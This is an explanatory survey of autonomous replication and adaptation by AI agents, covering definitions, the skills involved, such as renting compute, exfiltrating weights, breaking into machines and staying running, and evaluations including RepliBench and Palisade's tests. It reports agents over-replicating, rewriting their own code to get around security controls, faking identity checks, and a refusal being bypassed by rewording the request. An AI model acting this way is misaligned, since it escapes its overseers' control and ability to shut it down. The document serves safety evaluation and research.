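# Autonomous replication and adaptation by AI agents, and whether it takes general intelligence

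## What is autonomous replication and adaptation, and why was it proposed as a danger threshold?

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is an AI system's ability to gain resources, run new copies of itself and try another approach when one fails, all without human help. Researchers at ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the term in 2023. They proposed ARA as a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are due. Some people who study ARA think it consists of ordinary computer tasks, such as renting a server and installing software on it, that a system of modest ability could manage. Others think that combining those tasks in a changing world takes general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level competence at most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

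### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with that file and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file private and sell access over the internet, so customers send text to the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Others release what is called an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and they can't recall the model once it has been downloaded.

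A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness (some papers call it scaffolding), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A model joined to a harness that lets it act over many steps is a language-model agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the report that introduced ARA, gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a file called info.txt. The harness sends the model a prompt that states the goal and lists the kinds of action available. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then names an action, such as a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds both the command and its output to the end of the prompt. The prompt now contains the text of the file, so the model can return a summary as its next action. A bigger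 task, such as setting up a server, repeats this loop many more times.

A replica of such an agent is therefore a copy of both the model and its harness that runs and responds on another machine; an unused weights file doesn't count. An agent's abilities also depend on both parts. Kinniment and colleagues stress that testing one agent doesn't establish the limits of what its model could do, because someone may later build a better harness for the same weights or fine-tune them, which means training the model further on material they choose.

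### The 2023 definition

Kinniment and colleagues call a system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

1. make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
2. use money or other resources to get more computing power;
3. install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
4. recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

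The words "to the extent" make this a matter of degree, and the definition sets no amount of money, number of copies or length of survival that would count as a pass. It also covers both easy and hard versions of the same ability. Improving itself could mean tidying up the agent's own harness or training a stronger successor. Switching strategy could mean trying a second cloud company after the first turns the agent away, or working out an entirely new way to earn money. Some of the later disagreement probably comes from this looseness.

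Later writers have also shortened the list. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, defines autonomous replication as making copies, spreading across computing infrastructure and adapting to obstacles without human assistance, but doesn't include earning money. The forum essay *Personality self-replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework and rely on a language model for their thinking. Such an agent can spread by copying only the text files, though it then depends more on outside resources. It doesn't meet the 2023 definition because it never installs its own weights anywhere. Whether an AI has replicated itself therefore depends on the definition.

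The 2023 list does not include escape, though many readers would expect it to. A system can count as capable of ARA even if it cannot exfiltrate its weights, meaning copy them out of the place where its developer guards them, or escape its developer's control in any other way. Kinniment and colleagues left escape out because they wanted the threshold to bound the risk even when the weights have been leaked or stolen. The system may then have easy access to its own weights, and malicious people can fine-tune it to push its abilities towards their limit. If the threshold had required escape, a model could have passed as safe because it was unable to break out, and that verdict would have meant very little once someone leaked or stole the weights. Open-weight models are the clearest case, since their weights are already public.

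### Why copies outside control mark a line

The argument for a threshold is mostly about what evaluators can know. A developer running a model on its own servers has some idea how many copies are running, for how long, and with what access, and can judge the risk within those limits. Kinniment and colleagues argue that those limits no longer apply once a system can multiply outside human control, and that anyone who wants to bound the danger then has to consider what the system might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

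They describe several ways this could go badly. The copies could spend what they earn on making more copies and running faster. They could also fine-tune themselves, write better harnesses and possibly train more advanced successors, so the system would no longer be the one anybody had tested. They might work specifically on skills that could cause a catastrophe, such as designing biological weapons. Even if no single copy were especially clever, a large enough population could make ransomware, blackmail or payments to human criminals a serious problem.

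That last possibility matters for the dispute over general intelligence because the danger comes from scale, so each copy can have little skill. The other possibilities depend more on self-improvement, so the skill of the original system matters more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also warns that the usual controls, such as monitoring traffic to a developer's servers or switching servers off, stop working once a system can replicate reliably elsewhere.

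In 2023, the report's agents completed only the easiest of its twelve test tasks, and the report describes them as far from capable of ARA. The threshold was meant to be something people could measure and forecast in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both later listed autonomous replication in versions of their safety policies.

### Whether a system can, and whether it would

A system's capability is what it could do if it tried or if somebody made it try, while its propensity is whether it tries to replicate unasked. Kinniment and colleagues set out to test only capability, and took steps to keep propensity from affecting the results. Their models had been trained to refuse unethical requests. In one run, a staged attempt to trick a consenting student into revealing a university password, the model refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Human overseers edited out the refusals and let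 the run continue. This would invalidate a test of propensity, but it makes sense in a test of capability because someone who stole the model's weights might train it to stop refusing, and the evaluators wanted some idea of what it could do then.

Measuring propensity requires other experiments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports how often agents started more copies of themselves than they should have. This over-scaling rate was 100% for the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-72b and 80% for Qwen3-32b. Claude Sonnet 4, whose general abilities the report rates as comparable or superior, finished its tasks perfectly with a rate of zero. This is fairly direct evidence that a more capable model does not necessarily replicate more. Capability and propensity still seem somewhat related, because the report also found that within a single family of models, the larger ones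 carried a markedly higher risk.

A related study, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), tested different instructions, including one that explicitly forbade agents to take up computing resources on the cluster where they worked. In at least one case, the agents complied fully and all replication stopped. The study also found that agents were more likely to copy themselves recklessly when they acted without a reasoning step, which suggests that some of the excess replication was due to carelessness. Both studies measure how agents behave while working on an assigned task, which is quite different from an agent setting out to spread for its own reasons.

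There is little evidence on that more alarming case. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the safety group Palisade Research, notes that advanced agents have attempted to exfiltrate or replicate themselves in controlled tests, but typically after a specific trigger in the situation. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The lack of attempts in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a far larger number of agents would behave in ordinary use, but it does suggest that agents can become much more capable of replicating without becoming more inclined to do it.

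An agent with a low propensity to replicate could still be dangerous, because a person can direct it to do so. The Palisade paper treats this as a separate threat, in which somebody deliberately releases a self-replicating agent as a kind of worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer without human action). The threat then depends only on whether the agent is able to replicate. This is a large part of why researchers mostly argue about capability, and why the question of general intelligence is also about capability.

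### Ordinary tasks or general intelligence

The case that autonomous replication is a bundle of ordinary tasks starts from the steps an agent would have to take. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an Alignment Forum post that calls for a nonproliferation treaty, lists them: navigate the internet, open an account with a cloud company, pay for a machine, install the weights there and start the process again. He expects the early versions to be "very dumb", but he worries about them anyway. RepliBench, a set of tests for replication skills built by Black, Stickland and colleagues at UK AISI, splits autonomous replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new computers and persisting there for long periods. Each part has component tasks that test one skill at a time.

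UK AISI says that a model that can't perform all of RepliBench's component tasks likely can't replicate autonomously, but that succeeding at all of them wouldn't guarantee that it could. Showing that a model can replicate requires an end-to-end test, in which a single agent must carry out the whole process.

An agent could be good at every step of replication and still usually fail at the whole task. Suppose replication takes twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any error ends the attempt, the agent succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it can notice an error and retry that step once, with the same odds, each step fails only 0.25% of the time and the agent succeeds about 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real errors are not independent. For example, an agent that repeats the command that just failed gains nothing from the retry. But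 in this example the whole improvement comes from noticing failure and recovering, which is the "adaptation" in ARA.

The argument that ARA requires general intelligence rests on the need to adapt, and much of it comes from writing on other subjects. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares definitions of intelligence and settles on one in terms of adaptation, with artificial general intelligence as an artificial scientist. He does not discuss ARA, but if intelligence is adaptation, a system that copes with whatever it meets would seem to need a lot of intelligence. The same idea appears in arguments about self-replicating space probes. A probe that can't know its surroundings in advance must be able to adapt to any of them, and according to these arguments, that ability is general intelligence.

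A defender of the bundle might reply that this step is too quick for software, and that reply has some merit.

Under the 2023 definition, a system only has to recognise that a strategy is failing and adopt another. Rented servers are far more alike than planets are, and error messages often show what went wrong. Bennett himself says that artificial general intelligence has become "something of a Rorschach test", so a definition of it can't settle how much adaptation autonomous replication takes.

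Forum readers who replied to Segerie's post argued at length about the opposition a replicating AI would face. One sceptic said that most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing power, then largely accepted another reader's higher estimate that the tasks would take a decent but not amazing software engineer. The sceptic still thought ARA was an overrated threat from models in the broad human range of ability, because they would have to live at the fringes of society, fight off constant efforts to find them, and keep pace with the leading laboratories on far fewer computers. The sceptic accepted that a superintelligence could do all that. On this view, getting copies started takes modest skill, but keeping them going against determined people takes a great deal, and much of the dispute is about which of these achievements should be called ARA.

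An intermediate position is that replication could depend on general ability without requiring a human level of it. *SOCK* (2025), which introduces another replication benchmark, cites evidence that more capable models get further through the steps of replication, and suggests from this that general abilities transfer to replication.

### Three things the claim can mean

"ARA does not need general intelligence" can mean that a general-purpose model below human level is enough. Such a model is broadly trained and can attempt almost anything that people can put into words, but it has gaps that a competent person would not have. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, seems to expect trouble from systems roughly like this. After his group's test models copied themselves between computers on a controlled network, he told The Guardian that the point at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI was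 approaching rapidly (reprinted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*).

It can also mean that a small model suffices. Size here is the count of parameters (the numbers in the weights file), which determines what hardware a replica can run on. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert, Watkins, who points out that replicating a full language model is not like copying a small worm across a network. A smaller file makes this easier. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic said on 12 October 2026 that models under 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled to get through the entire sequence. However, a small language model is still general-purpose, since it has usually trained on text about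 many subjects. Its success would show that a small model can replicate, not that replication is a narrow skill.

The third meaning is that a specialised system suffices, one that is competent at one family of tasks through its training, tools or harness, and weak elsewhere. An example would be a model that has practised little except installing software on unfamiliar servers, inside a harness that handles payments by fixed rules. Ordinary malware is the extreme case. It "has been moving copies of itself around for decades", as the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says in the Futurism article, and copying alone takes no intelligence. But a conventional worm spreads by methods its author wrote into it and cannot devise new ones when those stop working, so it lacks the adaptation that the 2023 definition requires. It remains an open question how much of that adaptation a specialised system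 can gain from training and tools without also becoming broadly competent.

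## Which skills does a replicating agent need?

To copy itself, an agent has to obtain resources and the model weights, get onto another machine, install and start the model there, and keep it running. The copy then has to do the same. Most of this is ordinary system administration. The hard parts depend on the route the agent takes, and researchers disagree about which of them to include in lists of necessary skills.

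### From money to a working copy

An agent can rent a computer from a cloud company by opening an account, answering confirmation messages and paying. It has to know roughly how such services work and decide which machine to rent and how much to spend. This is routine administration, but the agents of 2023 were bad at it. Kinniment and colleagues report that their agents often failed to create accounts with web services such as email providers. For most tasks, the researchers supplied the accounts so they could test the later steps.

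Some companies also check who the customer is. An AI has no identity document, so it has to deceive them by faking one or finding a person to stand in for it. In one task from the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, the agent has to get past a simple check with a made-up identity card and a matching selfie. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives identity checks for cloud computing as an example of a step that models could not yet reliably complete.

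Earning the money is more open-ended. The agent has to choose a line of work, find out whether anybody will pay for it, and drop it if nobody will. It could beg or commit fraud instead, and the AI Security Institute also tests whether agents can persuade simulated people to give them money. The agent can't follow a manual for any of this because success depends on how other people react. It doesn't need to earn money if a human sponsor pays its bills.

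Next the agent needs its weights. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model can't normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to the disk that holds them can copy them like any other file. It only has to know which files to take. If the developer guards the weights, copying them becomes exfiltration, which may be the hardest part of replication. The agent must then get past defences that people built to stop it, and those people may notice the attempt and respond. In one RepliBench task, the agent must move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength, such as encryption.

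Getting onto a rented machine takes almost no skill, since the cloud company provides the login details. To break into somebody else's machine, though, the agent needs to know the common weaknesses of many kinds of software, and it has to decide which machine to try, what is probably wrong with it and when to move on. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around an open-weight model and released it in an isolated test network. They distinguish what a model knows from how well it reasons. A small model may correctly identify a server's weakness but fail to exploit it because it doesn't remember the exact form of the command. The researchers' harness looked up such facts and put them in the prompt. So at least some of the knowledge needed to break in can be stored outside the model, but the model still has to make the decisions.

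Installing and starting the model is also routine. The agent has to choose a machine with enough memory, install the software that runs the model, load the weights and check that the copy answers. In one task, Kinniment and colleagues gave each of four agents a cloud account and asked it to set up GPT-J, an older open-weight model. None finished, and they failed on steps that a competent administrator would find easy. One rented a large machine and downloaded suitable code but got no further, another never considered renting a smaller machine, and a third forgot to save the key it needed to log in.

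The copy then has to keep running. Recovering from crashes and reboots is the easy part, because a scheduled task can restart a program automatically, but even for this the agent needs some information about itself. One of the 2023 agents had to make sure that its harness would always restart. It guessed wrongly where the harness was, wrote a restart script based on that guess, and then tested the script by issuing a command to stop the harness. The agent would have shut itself down if the harness on that machine had been real rather than simulated.

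Keeping a copy running when someone wants to remove it is harder, and how hard depends on the opponent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test environment where an automated process periodically shuts down some of the running services. An agent could learn to anticipate this. A person who investigates where the copies came from and changes tactics when they reappear is a much more open-ended problem.

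In principle, an agent needs no new skill to repeat the chain, but the copy must have everything the original had, including its instructions. In the longest run in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent sent its original prompt to each new copy before starting it. Larger numbers of copies also need some coordination. Guan and colleagues had each agent reserve a target before attacking it, so that two copies would not waste effort on the same machine.

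Copying does not make the copies better at any of these skills. A copied weights file is exact, and Hintze argues that a model which replicates this way cannot evolve, because evolution needs inherited differences for selection to act on. Exact copies also share the same blind spots. To cope with something new, the agent has to change what it does, rewrite its harness or retrain its weights. Guan and colleagues found that their agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls, although nobody had instructed it to improve itself.

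### How heavy a copy is

The size of the weights file decides which machines can take a copy. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes per parameter, takes up

27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB.

It is possible to compress the file by storing each number less precisely. At 4 bits, which is half a byte, the same model takes up

27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB.

Real compressed files are somewhat larger because they also hold the numbers needed to undo the rounding. Compression usually makes the model a little less accurate.

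To run at a useful speed, a model should fit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. An A100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, has up to 80 GB, enough to hold the 54 GB version and leave 26 GB for the text the model is working on. Palisade ran its 27-billion-parameter model on one such card. The compressed version fits on a 24 GB gaming card with about 10 GB to spare. A 16 GB card would leave only 2.5 GB, which is tight for an agent whose prompt grows with every action. Hintze ran models of up to 30 billion parameters locally in 4-bit form, so this is already an ordinary way to use them.

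Larger models soon need more than one GPU. Palisade's largest model had 122 billion parameters, which would take up 244 GB at 2 bytes each. It ran on two GPUs with a combined 160 GB of memory, so the weights must have been compressed or part of the model must have been stored outside GPU memory.

Moving the file is less of an obstacle and doesn't take any cleverness. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 54 GB takes a little over seven minutes and 13.5 GB takes less than two. A connection a tenth as fast would need 72 and 18 minutes. That is slow for a worm, and a transfer of that size could attract attention.

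### How the route changes the skills

An agent that rents its machines needs to earn money, budget it and pass as a customer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes such a system, which pays for new hosts out of its own funds and treats each one as disposable. An agent that breaks into machines doesn't need these skills. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm ran on stolen computing power, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. But the worm needed to know how to hack and to find machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model.

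Few office computers have an 80 GB GPU, so the worm's copies on weak machines sent their reasoning requests to copies on machines with GPUs, and redirected the requests if one of those became unavailable. Guan and colleagues count both kinds of copy as replicas, but a copy on a weak machine is only a harness and cannot reason once it loses contact with every model.

The second choice is where to get the weights. An agent running an open-weight model can copy its own file to the new machine or download the same file from a public site. In most of Palisade's successful runs the agent copied the weights directly, but in some it noticed that they were available on Hugging Face, a site that hosts public models, and downloaded them from there without anyone suggesting it. This is a modest example of adaptation, and it makes the new copy depend on a company that could take the file down.

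A closed model has neither option unless it first exfiltrates its weights. When Palisade tested Claude and GPT models, which run on their developers' servers, the agents installed the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, on the target, so the model running there afterwards was different from the one that had done the work. I would call that installation by an AI, and whether the chain of installations continues depends on Qwen's skill. The results with closed models are therefore evidence about their skill at breaking in and installing a model, but they don't show those models replicating themselves.

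The last choice is whether to run a model on the copy's own machine or have the harness call a company's service over the internet. With a service, a copy is trivial to install because it needs only some program files, an access key and a machine as weak as a cheap laptop. However, the agent has to keep paying for an account or steal someone else's key, and the company can monitor the requests and cut them off. The worm of Guan and colleagues used no such service, so refusals and usage limits on a company's servers could not have stopped it.

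Each of these routes seems to include at least one step that isn't routine. An agent that rents machines must earn money or get past an identity check, one that uses stolen machines must break into them, and one that relies on a company's service must remain a customer. An agent that is hopeless at two of these steps could still replicate by the third route.

### Where the published lists differ

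METR's 2023 definition and RepliBench's four domains both include obtaining resources and installing copies. METR's definition also requires changing strategy after a failure, while RepliBench adds obtaining guarded weights and persisting on the new machines. Palisade splits the capability into hacking and copying, where copying covers the prompts, weights and harness. It scores each run on eight milestones. Four lead up to full control of the target, and the other four run from finding the model files to getting an answer from the copy.

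*SOCK* rates replication and persistence separately, each from 0 to 5. The replication scale starts with copying a file within a folder. The next stages are starting a new process, copying to a neighbouring container (a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer) and then reaching a remote machine. At the top of the scale, the agent spreads across networks and manages many copies. The persistence scale runs from no persistence, through hidden background processes and scheduled restarts, to survival inside the hardware. The benchmark's five tasks go no higher than level 2 on either scale.

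The *SOCK* tasks also don't involve a model's weights. Each container has about 1 GB of disk space and an allowance of about 10 MB of network traffic, so even the compressed 27-billion-parameter model would be more than thirteen times the size of the disk. The agent copies its own program code, so passing *SOCK* is a much smaller achievement than creating a working replica.

Two other definitions list different skills. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration and adaptation to the new environment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm.

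| Source | Earning money | Exfiltrating guarded weights | Changing approach after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Security Institute | Money or computing power | Yes | No separate domain |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | No | No, the weights are already at hand | No milestone for it |
| *SOCK* | No | No | Part of the score, but not of the levels |
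| Uuk and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, in the new environment |
| OpenAI | Resources of some kind | Not mentioned | Not spelled out |

The disagreement over exfiltration comes mostly from different starting points. Kinniment and colleagues left it out to allow for cases where the weights have leaked. Uuk and colleagues ask how a developer could lose control of a model on its own servers, where escape is a large part of the problem. Both choices make sense, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. For example, an open-weight agent that fails every exfiltration task in RepliBench can still download its own weights. The AI Security Institute treats failure on RepliBench as evidence against replication only "under the model we are considering", a model of replication that includes stealing the weights.

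Some lists of skills leave out money for practical reasons. *SOCK* omits it because financial access is complicated to simulate, although the paper calls buying computing power central to the higher levels of persistence. Even Kinniment and colleagues, who put making money first in their definition, had no task in which an agent earned any. The closest task was setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

An open-weight agent that can break into neglected servers and start copies that do the same, but can't earn money or keep an account open, would pass Palisade's test and fail the 2023 definition. Another agent might do freelance work, rent servers and install itself on them. It could satisfy the 2023 definition, but if it were bad at hacking it would fail Palisade's test. Neither list of skills is simply stricter than the other, so whether a model counts as capable of autonomous replication depends on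 which list is used.

OpenAI's definition is far more demanding than either. It counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The model also has to do this without capabilities that OpenAI tracks separately, such as cybersecurity, so an agent that spread by sophisticated hacking might not count. The definition dates from April 2025 and may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.

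The choice of skills also affects how the evidence is weighed. Uuk and colleagues judge each study partly by whether it covers the full scope of the capability, which requires first choosing a list of skills. They assessed two studies of autonomous replication, from a search that ended in August 2025. One suggested that AI agents have the capability and the other suggested that they don't, so they rated the evidence "speculative".

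Adaptation is the hardest skill to list, probably because an agent may need it at any step. The AI Security Institute derived its four domains using a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an outcome and works back through everything that has to happen first. Such a tree has branches for renting a server and copying a file, but no natural place for noticing that the server is the wrong one. *SOCK* gives credit for recovery from errors, but only as one component of a score that also rewards speed and stealth.

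Guan and colleagues found that their model, on its own, kept returning to approaches that had already failed, so they built a harness that counts failures and makes the agent try a different idea after several in a row. The 2023 definition's test is whether the system recognises failure, and the harness is part of the system, so this should count. But a rule for when to abandon an approach is easy to write. The model still has to come up with a better idea, which is the part of adaptation where general intelligence might matter.

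## How have evaluators tested these skills one at a time?

Evaluators have mostly tested the more concrete skills in the chain, because it is hard to test whether a system can come up with a better idea. A component task gives the agent one job, such as setting up a server, and supplies whatever the earlier steps would have produced. This is safer than letting an agent attempt the whole chain, and a failure points to the missing skill. The best-known component tests are METR's 2023 pilot, a set of tasks Google DeepMind published in 2024, and the AI Security Institute's RepliBench, released in April 2025.

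### The 2023 pilot

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and ran each one once on the same 12 tasks. The easy tasks included finding a password in a file system and looking up the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election. Somewhat harder tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and identifying two recent hires at a company and finding their email addresses. The hardest included the staged phishing attack on a consenting student and retraining a language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they made some progress on the others.

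The phishing run is a good example of how the agents failed. The agent sensibly began by researching the student, but it found the wrong person. An agent that can search the web and write a convincing message will still fail if it doesn't check that it has the right target.

The researchers chose tasks that were easier than ARA itself. To replicate, an agent would have to earn money, rent computers and run copies of itself, which involves many steps at least as hard as setting up a wallet or a server. An agent that can't do those tasks almost certainly can't replicate. An agent that passed all 12 tasks would only have met a minimum requirement, like someone who has passed the eyesight check for a driving licence but hasn't yet shown they can drive.

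Failure in the pilot was still fairly weak evidence of safety. Each agent attempted each task only once, for 48 runs in total, so an agent that would succeed three times in ten would probably have failed. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could make the same models substantially more competent, even if the training wasn't aimed at ARA. They also warned that the results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, such as those trained with 100 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods). To be confident about those models, evaluators would also have to test them partway through training.

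*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, a forum post published soon afterwards, describes another GPT-4 agent, which its author wrote independently and ran on a laptop. It completed every task that the original agents had completed, and also set up the Bitcoin wallet, which none of them had managed. It partly succeeded at counting the dogs in a photograph. It wrote a program that called an image-recognition service, but consistently misread the reply and reported one dog instead of three. It did worse than one of the original agents at installing GPT-J. The test conditions were not identical, because the author skipped three of the hardest tasks and could approve or edit each command before it ran. Still, the same family of model passed a different list of tasks with a different harness, which makes it hard to treat either list as the limit of what GPT-4 could do.

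The new agent in the rerun also refused some requests. It would not search the file system for a user's password, but it completed the task when the author asked it instead to find information related to the user's email address, which required the same work. Scoring the refusal as a failure would have implied that GPT-4 could not search a file system.

### DeepMind's tasks and the price of a hint

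Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first models of that name, covers self-proliferation (Google's term for much the same ability) in a single sentence. Agents built on the Pro and Ultra models attempted difficult tasks in the style of METR's, and Google did not find the agents close to succeeding on most of the tasks. This result doesn't show how far the agents were from succeeding, because an agent that fails at the last step of a task gets the same result as one that never gets started.

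DeepMind's 2024 tasks included a way to tell these skills apart. The AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version for other evaluators to run, lists ten tasks. Some are steps towards a working copy, such as setting up an email account or installing a model. Others relate more to resources or influence, such as building a product and getting a celebrity's endorsement. Three concern self-improvement: making a model run more efficiently, implementing a research paper, and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one).

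An agent can attempt each task from end to end or in separate milestones. If it fails a milestone in all ten unaided attempts, an expert steps in. At every step the agent produces 16 possible actions, listed from the one it rates most probable to the one it rates least probable, and the expert picks one that makes progress. The agent pays for this help in bits, a unit of information. If the expert picks the action in position *i*, the charge is

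log₂(*i* × (*i* + 1)) bits.

The first action on the list therefore counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the sixteenth as about 8.1. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, given by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of finding the useful action at each position, with earlier positions more likely. The number of bits is then the amount of information needed to identify that action.

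Suppose a milestone takes five steps. If the useful action comes first on the list at four of them and sixteenth at the other, the total is 4 × 1 + 8.1, or about 12 bits. If it comes second at every step, the total is about 13 bits. The totals are almost equal, even though the first agent needed one real insight from the expert and the second was slightly wrong at every step. So it helps to see the bits for each step as well as the total.

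This measure bears more directly on general intelligence than a pass rate does. When the right action is second on the list, the agent has already thought of it, and extra training or a better harness might move it up. If none of the 16 listed actions is right, the agent lacks the knowledge or the idea, and an expert who can only choose from the list can't help.

DeepMind's tasks involve the live internet, so the AI Security Institute has a person approve every action by default, since an agent could send spam or delete files. It also encrypts the solutions and hints, because a future model trained on them could pass without having the skill.

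Google did not regularly publish results on self-proliferation. The safety summary in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers four risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Some of these overlap with replication skills, but a cybersecurity score doesn't show whether an agent can install and run a copy of itself.

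### RepliBench

RepliBench is much larger than either of the earlier sets, with 86 tasks in 20 families of related tasks, which often range from easy to hard. The AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on it, the most capable at the time, and concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the component skills and were improving rapidly.

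The best of the five was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the AI Security Institute counted only the hardest variants. These scores use a measure called pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

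An agent that succeeds one time in five has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An agent needs to succeed only about one time in fifteen to reach 50%.

| Success rate on one attempt | pass@10 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 6.7% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

"Above 50% on 15 of 20 families" therefore doesn't mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually succeeded at the tasks in those 15 families when it tried. A family also has about four tasks on average, so its score may combine tasks that the model nearly always solves with tasks that it never solves.

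Such a generous measure makes sense in a safety test because a replicating agent, or a person directing one, could make many attempts, and in some cases a single success would be enough. An agent can try to rent a server ten times with little consequence. The measure is less suited to getting guarded weights out of a laboratory, since the first failure may alert the people guarding them.

Pass@10 also depends on someone being able to tell which attempt succeeded. In a test, the scoring program does this, but an agent on its own has to check its own work. That is easy when a failed server returns an error, and much harder when a copy starts normally but will stop working the next time its machine restarts. Even with a high pass@10, an agent that can't recognise its failures could discard its one good attempt or build on a bad one.

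### What the models could and could not do in 2025

The models did best where a task had a well-defined interface, such as a cloud company's website or a payment system with fixed commands. The AI Security Institute found that the models could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose suitably sized machines and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They could also write programs that spread themselves and exfiltrate weights past simple security. METR's agents could not rent and set up a server two years earlier, so models had gone from failing at much of the routine administration in the chain to doing it fairly reliably.

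All the models struggled with the identity check. They often drew the identity card from scratch with a simple graphics library, and the results were far too crude. Sometimes they used an image generator or combined the two methods. This looks to me more like a lack of tools than of intelligence, because a person with only the same graphics library would probably do badly too. The AI Security Institute expected later models to score substantially better because image generators had improved since it ran the test.

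The models struggled to set up, from scratch, copies that would keep running reliably, and this difficulty is harder to attribute to tools. In Recursive Replication, the RepliBench task closest to real replication, the agent has to create copies of itself across a network of machines, and the scoring includes whether a copy can then do the same. This work has no set procedure to follow, and the agent has to anticipate what will go wrong after it has finished, in conditions it can't yet see. More realistic defences around the weights also stopped the models, though an open-weight model wouldn't face them.

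These results count against the idea that every step in the chain needs general intelligence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many gaps that a competent engineer would not have, yet it could complete most of the steps at least occasionally. The results give much weaker support to the idea that a specialised system would be enough, because all five models were broadly trained and the scores don't show how much of that breadth each task used.

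### The scores after April 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked these skills over a longer period. It apparently came out in December 2025, the date on the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The best model released in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

These figures are average success rates over ten attempts at each task, not pass@10 scores, so one lucky run doesn't count as a full success. The rise is therefore more impressive than it would be on April's pass@10 scale, where a model can score 60% while failing nine times in ten. But the figures cover 11 of the 20 families, so 60% is not a score for RepliBench as a whole. A model could also average 60% by always succeeding at some tasks and never at others.

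In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at replicating onto the new machines and keeping access to them, much the same weaknesses as in the spring. The overall average obscures these weaknesses, which matter most for ARA. If an agent can rent servers but can't keep a copy running on them, raising its rental score from 80% to 95% improves its average without bringing it much closer to replication.

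The AI Security Institute's scores cover only models released up to October 2025. As of late 2026 they are about a year old, and because scores have been rising so steeply, they probably understate how well current models would do on the same tasks. The more striking results since then have come from end-to-end tests like those in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

### From the parts to the whole

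The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to. Component tasks test skills separately, so they don't show whether a model can combine them.

Each task starts from a correct state. If the job is to install a model on a server, the server already exists, the login works and the machine is the right size. In a real chain of tasks, the agent has to work with the results of its own earlier decisions, including the bad ones. It may have rented a machine that is too small, or lost the key to it, and then it faces a different installation task from the one it would have passed in a test.

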